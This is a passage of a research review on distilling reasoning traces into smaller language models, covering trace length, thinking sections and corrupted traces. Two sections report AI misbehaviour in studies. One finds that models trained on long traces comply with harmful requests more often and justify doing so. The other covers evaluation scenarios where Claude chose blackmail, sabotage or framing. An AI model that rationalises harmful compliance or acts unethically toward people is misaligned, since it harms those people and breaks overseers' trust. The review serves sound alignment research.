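They tested this on sums with 5 to 15 operations, which require no mathematical knowledge beyond arithmetic. After training on 8,000 long traces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote 3,600 tokens per problem instead of 600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. Accuracy gradually recovered with more training data.

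Small students may also fail because their answers reach the length limit before they finish. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) varied trace length by creating teachers from the averaged weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model, mixed in different proportions. All teachers solved the same problems, and the students had between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Students' accuracy rose as the traces got shorter, mostly because fewer answers hit the length limit. Among finished answers, accuracy fell as traces got shorter in eight of nine combinations of teacher and student. This doesn't prove that long traces taught better reasoning, because the students trained on them finished fewer and easier problems.

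A compromise between long and short often works best. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same averaging method with 32-billion-parameter teachers and 3-billion-parameter students, and the best students usually came from a teacher between the two extremes. Li, Yue and colleagues got a similar benefit by mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones, which raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 45.9%, above its score with either kind alone. For still smaller students, the choice of length may matter less than whether to fine-tune at all. Kim and colleagues' students scored lower than they had before fine-tuning in 41 of 54 cases, and did so even with the chat model's short traces in six of the nine combinations.

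## Training with and without the thinking section

Experiments that compare long traces with short ones usually change the solution as well as its length, because each kind of trace comes from a different model or a fresh attempt at the problem. Ren and colleagues avoided this by making the short traces from the long ones. Their teacher, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, explores each problem in a thinking section, enclosed in a pair of markers, and then writes a tidy step-by-step solution. They collected one correct output for each of 20,480 maths problems, made a second copy of the data without the thinking sections, and fine-tuned the same starting models on each copy.

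Both versions contain a worked solution, so this experiment compares a long trace with a short one, not a trace with a bare answer.

### Identical questions and solutions

The students were base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. Each run made eight passes through the data, or 640 training steps. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. Its last column comes from a run on human-written solutions to the same problems. These solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps.

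| Test | Before fine-tuning | With thinking | Without thinking | Human solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 74.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.8% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 59.0% |
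| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% |

The student trained with the thinking section scores much higher on AIME than the one trained without it, which barely improves on the base model. Including the thinking section also adds about 15 points in programming and science, although every training problem was in maths.

The student trained without the thinking section scores 2.8 points higher on IFEval. The gap is small, but it goes the same way in all five models for which the paper reports both versions. Ren and colleagues point out that this test rewards following instructions more than long reasoning.

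Training on short solutions can also lower a model's scores. The student trained on human solutions scores below the base model on every test in the table, while the one trained on Qwen3-32B's short solutions scores above it. Familiarity could explain part of this gap, since Qwen3-32B and the student belong to the same family. But InternLM2.5-20B, from a different family, shows a similar gap on MATH500, scoring 57.9% with Qwen's short solutions and 45.7% with the human ones. The steps that the human solutions leave out are therefore a likely cause.

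Both students train on the same problems and solutions, but they write different amounts when tested. The student trained with thinking averages 16,900 tokens per answer on AIME and 12,500 in programming, compared with 3,500 and 1,100 for the student trained without it. Some of the advantage may come from this extra computation at test time rather than from learning to solve problems better. A useful control would be to sample several answers from the student trained without thinking, up to the same total number of tokens, and take the most common one.

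### Traces from a number game

To test whether the maths in the thinking section matters, Ren and colleagues replaced the maths problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Given 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, a player might try 4 × 6 + 25, get 49, backtrack, and then find 25 × 4 − 6. Qwen3-32B's traces for the game contain many such attempts, along with backtracking and checks, but no geometry, algebra or probability.

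Qwen3-14B scored 41.7% on AIME after training on 20,000 of these traces, compared with 17.0% after training on real maths solutions without a thinking section. Training on the traces also led to higher scores on MATH500 (91.5%), programming (43.8%) and science (53.0%), but a lower score on MMLU-Pro (65.4%), which depends more on knowledge. The IFEval score of 61.3% was below the base model's.

This is some of the best evidence that long traces teach reusable procedures. A student can't learn AIME geometry from Countdown, but it can learn to try an approach, recognise when that approach fails, and go back and try another. As further evidence, training on long traces for programming problems raised the same model's AIME score to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% it reached with maths traces.

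However, the result depends heavily on the student. The table gives the scores of six base models before and after training on Countdown traces.

| Student | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 91.5% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 87.6% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% | 83.8% | 11.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.7% | 83.6% | 8.0% | 19.7% |
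| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9% | 57.1% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The four models that started above 65% on MATH500 improved a great deal, while the two that started below 60% hardly changed. Size alone doesn't explain this, because InternLM2.5-20B, the largest of the six, was one of the two that hardly changed. Training on the maths traces with thinking raised its MATH500 score to 80.3%, so it was able to learn from long traces. Ren and colleagues conclude that a procedure such as backtracking helps a model only if it already knows enough maths to apply it.

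InternLM's failure also suggests that extra computation is not enough. After training on Countdown, it wrote an average of 19,400 tokens per AIME problem, about twice as many as Qwen3-14B, but solved almost none of the problems.

Pre-training may instead explain the gains in the table. All four models that improved belong to the Qwen family, and their pre-training data may already have contained reasoning of this kind. The Countdown traces would then prompt them to use a habit they already had instead of teaching them a new one. The experiment also doesn't include a version of the Countdown data with the thinking removed, so it can't separate the effect of the exploration from the effect of practising any task with a clear right answer.

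### Performance falls before it rises

Many researchers hold that supervised fine-tuning leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning leads them to generalise. Ren and colleagues first reproduced a result that supports this view. After one pass (80 steps) through the data with thinking, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, but it improved little in programming and science and got worse at following instructions. They then kept training the model and tested it along the way. The table compares its results with those of the model trained without thinking, which has no reported result at step 20.

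| Step | Programming: with | Programming: without | Science: with | Science: without | Instructions: with | Instructions: without |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 14.8% | – | 28.3% | – | 36.1% | – |
| 40 | 37.4% | 36.7% | 39.2% | 44.4% | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| 80 | 43.3% | 35.9% | 49.0% | 45.5% | 59.6% | 65.8% |
| 160 | 48.3% | 40.3% | 52.7% | 49.2% | 63.5% | 69.1% |
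| 320 | 53.8% | 40.4% | 60.9% | 48.0% | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| 640 | 55.1% | 40.3% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 68.9% | 71.7% |

Training with thinking produces a deep dip and then a recovery that continues for several passes, while training without it produces no comparable dip in these results. Which format does better therefore depends on when training stops. In science, the version without thinking is 5 points ahead at step 40 but 15 points behind by step 640.

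The dip and recovery appeared in all three runs with different random seeds, when training on programming traces, and in runs with IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Google's Gemma3-27B also improved greatly by the end, but its scores fluctuated more during training.

During the dip, the student's answers become far too long. Its science answers grow from about 1,000 tokens before training to 23,000 at step 20, then shrink to 9,000 by the end. On the instruction-following test at step 20, answers average 28,200 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so many of them probably never finish. At least part of the dip therefore occurs because the student doesn't reach an answer, not necessarily because it has lost knowledge.

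Like the small student models that Luo and colleagues trained, this model seems to pick up the style of long reasoning first. In its wrong science answers, phrases such as "wait" and "try again" appear 26 times per 1,000 tokens at step 40 and 10 times at step 640. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derives an unmanageable equation and repeatedly writes that it is stuck until it runs out of space. At step 640, it makes an arithmetic mistake on the same problem but catches it by solving the problem a second way and comparing the results.

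How much training is enough depends on the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as well as the number of examples. In two runs with the same batch size and number of steps, a student that went through 2,500 problems eight times scored 61.7% on AIME and 59.9% in science, while one that went through 20,000 problems once scored 48.0% and 46.8%. At a fifth of the usual learning rate, the model's score for following instructions was still only 41.6% after two passes. Too much training can also lower accuracy. With the rate doubled and held constant for sixteen passes, AIME accuracy peaked at 56.7% and then fell to 37.0%.

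Comparing formats with one short training schedule is therefore likely to underrate long traces. Training on each format until scores level off, and testing at several points along the way, would avoid this. Even then, the best schedule may differ between formats.

Replacing the Qwen teacher with DeepSeek-R1 left the overall pattern the same. The 14-billion-parameter student's performance again dipped and recovered, and its final scores on MATH500 and in programming were within two points of the earlier ones. Its AIME score was lower, at 59.3%, but still 42 points above the score of the student trained without thinking. Any harm from R1's branching is small compared with that difference.

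However, some individual scores changed noticeably. The student of R1 scored 63.6% on MMLU-Pro, 10.8 points below the student of Qwen3-32B and below the student trained without thinking. For Qwen3-8B, R1's traces led to a higher score in programming (42.1% against 31.0%) but a lower one on AIME (40.0% against 47.7%).

### Which students benefit from thinking

Model size affects transfer to other subjects even more than it affects maths performance. The table shows how many points a student model gains or loses when its training data includes the thinking section.

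| Student | AIME | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.7 | −1.6 | −17.7 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +19.0 | +2.4 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +34.4 | −0.8 | +3.4 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +49.0 | +14.8 | +15.0 | −2.8 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | +11.7 | +8.1 | +5.7 | −5.7 |

The Qwen3 students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters gain a lot in maths but almost nothing in programming or science. Only the largest Qwen3 student gains clearly in all three. An experiment with only the smaller models would have suggested that thinking helps in the training subject but does not transfer to others.

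Any fine-tuning can teach a base model to state its answer in the required form, so the effect of the thinking section has to be measured against fine-tuning without it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 14.6% on science questions with four options, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. It improved to about 38% with either version of the data. The thinking section therefore added nothing in science, although a comparison with the base model alone would have credited it with a gain of 23 points.

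Much of the smallest student's trouble comes from failing to stop. After training with thinking, Qwen3-1.7B still averaged 28,200 tokens per science question, close to the token limit, compared with 9,000 for Qwen3-14B. On a number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. This matches the earlier finding that small students trained on long traces lose many points by failing to finish.

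To see what the smaller student had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues computed the probabilities that the 1.7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter students gave to each token in eleven long training traces. The larger model gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Some of its clearest advantages were on words at turning points in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". Ren and colleagues suggest that the small model learns to calculate but doesn't learn when to change its approach. This is weak evidence, because two models' probabilities can differ more on words that are hard to predict.

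### Weaker refusals

The thinking section also changed how the students responded to harmful requests, even though the training data contained only maths. Ren and colleagues gave each model 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge whether it complied fully. They also counted responses with several self-justifying phrases, for example an appeal to educational purposes. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

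| Training | Full compliance | Self-justifying responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Without thinking | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| With thinking | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Training with thinking also raised compliance much more than training without it in Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B. Neither version of the data includes any refusals, so a lack of practice at refusing can't explain the difference. The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training with thinking, a model would typically begin with a warning, reason its way to answering, and give the harmful content with caveats.

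Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be another form of generalisation. Long traces train a model to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and when a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse.

The matched data are strong evidence that the thinking text caused the larger drop in refusals, but the evidence that self-justification is the mechanism is weaker. Compliance and self-justification rose and fell together during training with thinking, with a correlation of 0.98, but something else, such as longer responses, could have caused both. Longer responses also have more chances to contain the phrases that the detector counts. Training without thinking raised self-justification from 6.3% to 31.0% with only a small rise in compliance. A more direct test of the mechanism would be to remove the self-justifying passages partway through a response and let the model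 continue.

### Showing the reasons for a decision

Reasoning in training data can also improve a model's behaviour, if the reasoning is about that behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, made by their employer, Anthropic. They tested it on fictional scenarios that gave it a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Before the fine-tuning, it acted unethically in 22% of cases.

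For training, they generated a large set of similar scenarios, had Claude respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the responses, which were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Fine-tuning on the best set of these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

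In both cases, every training response shows acceptable behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from examples that also give good reasons for the behaviour. The reasons were in the visible response because the model's separate thinking section was turned off.

The experiment comes close to comparing responses with and without reasons on the same prompts, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers filtered each set of responses separately, so the remaining scenarios may differ. They got similar results after cutting each set to exactly 8,000 examples, but the scenarios could still differ between the sets. The extra instruction may have changed the model's actions as well as its explanations, for instance by making it raise concerns with people more often.

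Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, says the researchers rewrote the responses to include deliberation, whereas the technical account describes sampling new ones. Rewriting could have added reasons while keeping each decision fixed, which sampling does not guarantee.

The same study also tested training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, a dataset much less like the evaluation. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios in which the AI faces the dilemma, and it gave better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The responses had gone through a final rewrite to bring them closer to Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and act. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate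 of unethical choices rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewrite changed only the responses, so this is a cleaner comparison of two ways of answering the same prompts, although the rewrite could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

These results are compatible with the loss of refusals. Long traces about maths show persistence and contain nothing about when to stop, while the responses in Anthropic's experiments include reasons for holding back. What a model learns from a trace seems to depend on the subject of the reasoning as well as its length.

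### When a reasoning model trains on data without reasoning

The base models in these comparisons had no established habit of writing a thinking section, but a model that has this habit can lose it. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions, using outputs that explained each answer but had no thinking section. They then measured how often a response still contained a complete, non-empty thinking section, which they call valid reasoning whether or not the reasoning is correct.

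The missing thinking section took two forms in the training data. One version had an empty block, with the closing marker straight after the opening one, and the other had no block. On new chemistry questions, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces produced valid reasoning 71% of the time after training with empty blocks and 0% of the time after training with no block. On GSM8K, which was outside the training subject, the figures were 100% and 58%.

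One possible reason is that a model trained without a block learns to begin with the explanation, while a model trained with an empty one still learns to open the block and may then fill it. But the effect varied between models:

- Qwen3-8B lost all valid reasoning in chemistry with either version. On GSM8K it kept more when the block was missing, and fell to 60% with empty blocks.
- Nemotron-7B also lost all valid reasoning in chemistry with either version, but kept nearly all of it on GSM8K.
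- Olmo-3-7B kept about 60% in chemistry with either version. On GSM8K it kept 80% with empty blocks and 45% with none.

Accuracy can improve even as a model's thinking sections disappear. This happened with Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B in chemistry, where they ended with 50% to 57% of answers correct. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B trained with empty blocks scored 80% overall but 98% on the responses that still contained valid reasoning. Training apparently made the model less likely to reason, not worse at it, although the problems on which it still reasoned may have been easier.

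A simple remedy is to keep the empty block in the text but leave it out of the loss, so that the model isn't trained to write nothing there. This preserved much more valid reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. It did not improve on the empty block alone for the Llama model, whose valid reasoning in chemistry was 62% with this method and 71% without it.

Twist and colleagues also tried filling in the missing reasoning with short summaries that GPT-5-mini wrote after seeing each question and its correct answer. The Llama model then produced valid reasoning almost every time on all the tests. Olmo-3-7B got worse, falling to 24% in chemistry and 22% on GSM8K, mostly because it started thinking sections that it never closed. Most of these failures on GSM8K came well before the length limit, so running out of space was not the main cause.

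## Fine-tuning on wrong, irrelevant and reworded traces

Adding or removing a whole thinking section changes many properties of a trace together. To estimate the effect of a single property, several research groups have taken good traces and changed only that property. In the clip problem, they might change 48/2 = 24 to 48/2 = 31, put the addition before the division, insert a step about apple pies, or reword the steps without changing their content. If a student trained on the altered traces scores lower than one trained on the intact traces, the difference is an estimate of how much that property contributed.

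The estimates are rough because most kinds of damage change more than one property of a trace. Deleting steps also shortens the trace, and traces with wrong answers tend to come from harder problems. Damage also has no common scale, so nobody can say whether altering half the numbers in a trace is a bigger change than moving half its steps.

### Wrong answers from a model, right answers from people

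Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 write 64 solutions to each training problem. They picked one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer where possible, which gave them two training sets. They fine-tuned student models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on each set, and also on human solutions where those existed. The table gives the highest accuracy each student reached.

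| Test and student | Human solutions | Model traces, right answers | Model traces, wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 70% | 69% |
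| Programming, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Programming, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 38% | 21% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 34% | 18% |

The Gemma and Llama students scored higher when trained on the teacher's wrong traces than on human solutions, on all three tests that allow the comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so only in programming, and scored slightly higher with human solutions on MATH and GSM8K. The teacher rarely got a GSM8K problem wrong, which left only 594 training examples, but the gap for Gemma and Llama on that test is far too large to be chance. The evidence from MATH is weaker, because the test has 500 problems and Gemma-2-2B's 2-point lead comes from about ten of them. These comparisons also use each student's best score, and using averages would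 reverse one result, since Llama averaged 15% on MATH with wrong traces and 17% with human solutions.

The human solutions were also a weak baseline. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in its prompt, and training on 7,500 human solutions did not raise its score above that. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K, and its scores hardly changed after training on any of the three sets.

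Wrong traces can teach a model something partly because much of their reasoning is right. In one problem, a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. One of the teacher's traces correctly split this into three cases but counted six ways to pick two courses out of three, when there are only three, and so reached 15 instead of 9. Another trace counted the same case three times and got 9 by luck, so it passed the answer filter. Chandra and colleagues read 20 traces with wrong answers and 20 with right answers from two teachers. They found only minor problems in 13 of the traces with wrong answers, and faulty reasoning in 6 of those with right answers.

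On Countdown, by contrast, all three students were about twice as accurate when trained on correct traces as when trained on wrong ones. A MATH solution can contain a slip and still use a sound method, but the whole task in Countdown is to find the one combination of numbers that hits the target, and a wrong trace doesn't contain that combination. Even so, students trained on wrong traces did better than the same models prompted with four examples.

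### Random errors and consistent errors

Chandra and colleagues also asked the teacher for solutions that were wrong throughout, to test how much error a student can tolerate. One solution calculates how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. It multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and reaches 9.26 instead of 3. They mixed these traces with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

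| Share of traces that are wrong throughout | Accuracy on MATH |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

A familiar style is not enough if the reasoning is bad. When fine-tuned on only flawed traces, the student scored below the 12% it had reached zero-shot before fine-tuning, even though the flawed traces were as familiar to it as the correct ones. Its loss at the start of training was between 0.55 and 0.59 on every mixture, compared with 0.86 on human solutions.

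Li, Cao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and its average score on four maths tests rose from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper's table gives the starting average as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.) Training instead on the same number of traces with wrong answers gave 63.1%. Replacing 70% of all digits with random ones, producing errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, gave 62.0%. When they replaced every digit, the score fell to 2.7%.

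A simple calculation suggests why the collapse comes so late. If 70% of the digits are replaced with random ones, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are untouched and another 7% are replaced by the same digit. Each of the other nine digits appears 7% of the time, so a student that learns these frequencies still gives the correct digit the highest probability. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student can't learn from the traces which one to write. This calculation ignores the effect of earlier wrong numbers in the trace, but it fits both results.

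Random errors can cancel out in this way across thousands of examples, but invented formulas can't if they bias the student in the same direction each time or if every later step depends on them. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that models tolerated many isolated mistakes in their training data but were very sensitive to errors that corrupted all the steps after them.

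### Steps out of order and steps from other problems

Li, Cao and colleagues next had another model split each thinking section into steps wherever the reasoning changed course, for example to check a result or start again. Then they shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, but left the solution after the thinking section intact. The table gives the student's average score for each change. With intact traces, the average was 66.3%.

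| Change | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | All steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

One of the four tests has only 30 problems and another has only 40, so a single problem on the smaller one moves the average by 0.8 points. Differences of 2 or 3 points therefore mean little, but the losses in the last two columns are much larger.

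Students trained on shuffled or replaced steps learned the style of each step but not how one step leads to the next. After training on fully shuffled traces, they opened more than 92% of responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on replaced steps, they referred to earlier attempts that didn't exist, or announced a second case without a first. Words like "wait" seem to matter little in themselves, since students still scored 63.0% after training on otherwise intact traces with every sentence containing such a word removed.

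Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact, which is too strong given how training on consistently wrong reasoning affected Gemma. Replacing steps also changes the content, since a combinatorics step in a geometry problem is irrelevant as well as out of place. Both studies are consistent with a narrower reading, that a student model needs traces in which each step follows from the question and the text before it. Shuffling breaks this even though every statement stays true, because a result can now come before the working that produced it. Small transformers similarly struggled with sums whose first digit depended on calculations they hadn't written yet.

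Accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply with the distractor formats in Prasad and colleagues' comparison, even though these formats keep the complete relevant solution at the end, after the irrelevant text.

| Unrelated solutions before the right one | 4-billion-parameter student | 1-billion-parameter student |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 23.0% | 2.4% |

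With eight distractors, the larger student still did better than with bare answers (14.9%), but the smaller one did worse (3.6%). Lack of practice probably isn't the cause, since every student trained for the same number of steps and each example contained a complete relevant solution. But at test time, a student trained with eight distractors has to write nearly 800 tokens about other problems before it returns to the one in the question. Researchers could measure the effect of this extra text by making the student start with its final attempt.

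### What ten examples can teach

Training on damaged traces may improve a student only by getting it to write out steps, which it could already do, and not by teaching it any maths. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, tested this with training sets of ten examples, too few to teach much maths. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pre-trained extensively on maths, for 20 passes through each set.

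| Ten training examples | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---:|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 37.8% |
| Worked solutions, right answers | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions, wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Steps out of order | 52.4% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Working that doesn't match the solution | 46.7% |
| Answers only | 8.3% |

Ten good examples brought the model close to the version its developers had fully trained to follow instructions. Scores on MATH500 varied by only about half a point across five random sets of ten, so the gain didn't depend on a lucky choice of examples. Using up to 2,500 examples from each source dataset instead of ten didn't raise the average further.

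Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from imitating the form of a solution, which is convincing for this model and this amount of data. The student trained on answers alone had probably learned to skip its working, and scored far below its starting point. But the content also mattered. Disrupting the order of the parts or the match between them lowered the score by 12 to 17 points, while wrong answers lowered it by less than 2. Li, Cao and colleagues, using 4,618 long traces, also found that such disruption did more harm than wrong answers.

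The result also depends on what the student model has already learned. The same ten examples raised Llama-3.1-8B only from 3.6% to 11.2% on a slightly larger set of tests, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9% to 10.2%. The fully trained versions of these two models scored 38.9% and 37.8%, so the students had much more to learn than how to lay out a solution. The study also doesn't show that larger sets of long traces work only through imitation, because its teachers mostly wrote short solutions and the long traces from DeepSeek-R1 worked poorly when there were only ten.

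### Mixtures of right and wrong traces

In the maze experiments, models trained with some traces swapped solved fewer mazes than models trained with all or none swapped. If the same held for pretrained models, a dataset with a few wrong traces could do more harm than one in which every trace is wrong.

When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the 4-billion-parameter student's training data with traces that led to wrong answers, the geometric mean of its scores on all six tests fell from 32.6% to 20.6% with short prose and from 42.0% to 29.2% with free prose. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, students trained only on wrong GSM8K traces did as well as those trained on right ones. Prasad and colleagues suggest that mixing right and wrong traces gives the student contradictory signals, but they didn't train a student on wrong traces alone. The two experiments also used different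 models and very different amounts of data.

Experiments that varied the proportion of flawed traces in a pretrained student's training data found no such dip. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell steadily as the proportion rose to 100%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen's score also fell steadily, though that experiment varied the share of steps within each trace that came from other problems.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained five student models on long maths traces from Qwen3-8B. One training set had about 3,660 traces with right answers, another had the same number with wrong answers, and a third combined the two. The table gives average scores on four maths tests and on three tests outside maths, which cover general knowledge and reasoning.

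| Student | Maths: right | Maths: wrong | General: right | General: wrong | General: both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

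On the general tests, each student's score differed by less than a point between training on the mixture and training on wrong traces alone. The mixed set had twice as many examples, which could hide some harm from mixing, but a dip like the one in the maze experiments seems unlikely here.

Students trained on wrong traces scored 10 to 15 points higher on these tests than those trained on right ones. Tian, Ma and colleagues argue that wrong traces are more varied, so the student fits them more slowly and is less likely to pick up shortcuts specific to maths. When the training questions were on general knowledge instead, students trained on wrong traces scored only 2 points higher on maths on average, but all four Qwen students did better on the general tests with right traces.

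The errors themselves may not be what helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the wrong maths traces by type of error, it labelled 71% of them "Evaluation System". If that label refers to grading errors, many of the traces may have been right. The wrong traces may also come from harder problems, which can be better training material. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the benefit is 21 points on MMLU-Pro but only 3 on a test of medical questions, so part of it may depend on how student models answer a particular test.

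*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also found that wrong traces could be helpful, and a model that graded their intermediate steps judged most of the steps correct. But when the researchers replaced the wrong traces with the same number of additional correct ones, general reasoning scores were similar, so the wrong traces had no special advantage.

None of these experiments repeats the maze design exactly. An exact repeat would require fine-tuning a pretrained model on datasets where a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the traces belong to other problems. Ordinary wrong traces may not cause the same dip, because they still contain steps that the student model can use, so the model may never have to learn a second way of answering.

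### Rewording human solutions

Chandra and colleagues attribute the weak results with human solutions mainly to people writing in a style far from the student's own. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The 9B model's 37% was higher than its score with the teacher's own correct traces. In programming, Gemma-2-2B improved from 22% to 28%, Llama-3.1-8B from 40% to 45%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 28% to 46%.

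This is good evidence that wording matters, since the method of each solution should have stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the gain comes from wording closer to the student model's own. The rewording lowered the average perplexity of the MATH solutions only from 4.00 to 3.87, a small change for a gain of up to 7 points. The reworded solutions may also be better in other ways. In the paper's printed example, the reworded version describes the geometry more explicitly and ends with the exact answer line the prompt asks for, which the human version lacks. Adding only that line to the human solutions would show how much of the gain comes from the answer's format.

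### Traces the student wrote itself

If closeness were all that mattered, the best traces would be the student's own. Chandra and colleagues tried this on MATH as well.

| Student and answers | Own traces | Traces from Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B, right answers | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, wrong answers | 15% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right answers | 23% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers | 20% | 23% |

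Gemma-2-2B learned more from traces written by the larger model in its family than from its own. For traces with right answers, this could be because Gemma-2-2B solved only 1,295 of the training problems, while the larger model solved 5,809. But Gemma-2-2B produced more wrong traces than the larger model, and training on them still led to a lower score. The larger model's wrong traces probably contained smaller mistakes and more sound reasoning.

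Switching to another model's style may do more damage to students that already write long traces. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking to write less on easy problems, using 1,000 traces cut down to what each problem seemed to need. The student scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition, when trained on traces it had written itself. It scored 43.3% and 26.7% when trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

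Each test has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to two and eight problems. The eight-problem difference is probably exaggerated. In the paper's main results, which average 16 answers per problem, the same student scored only 32.7% on HMMT with the method that uses self-written traces, and 30.8% after training on curated outside traces that the researchers had not shortened. A 32-billion-parameter student did clearly better on AIME 2025 with the curated traces (64.8%) than with the shortening method (51.0%). Both training sets in the smaller comparison also left the 4-billion-parameter student well below the 73.3% it had scored on AIME before training.

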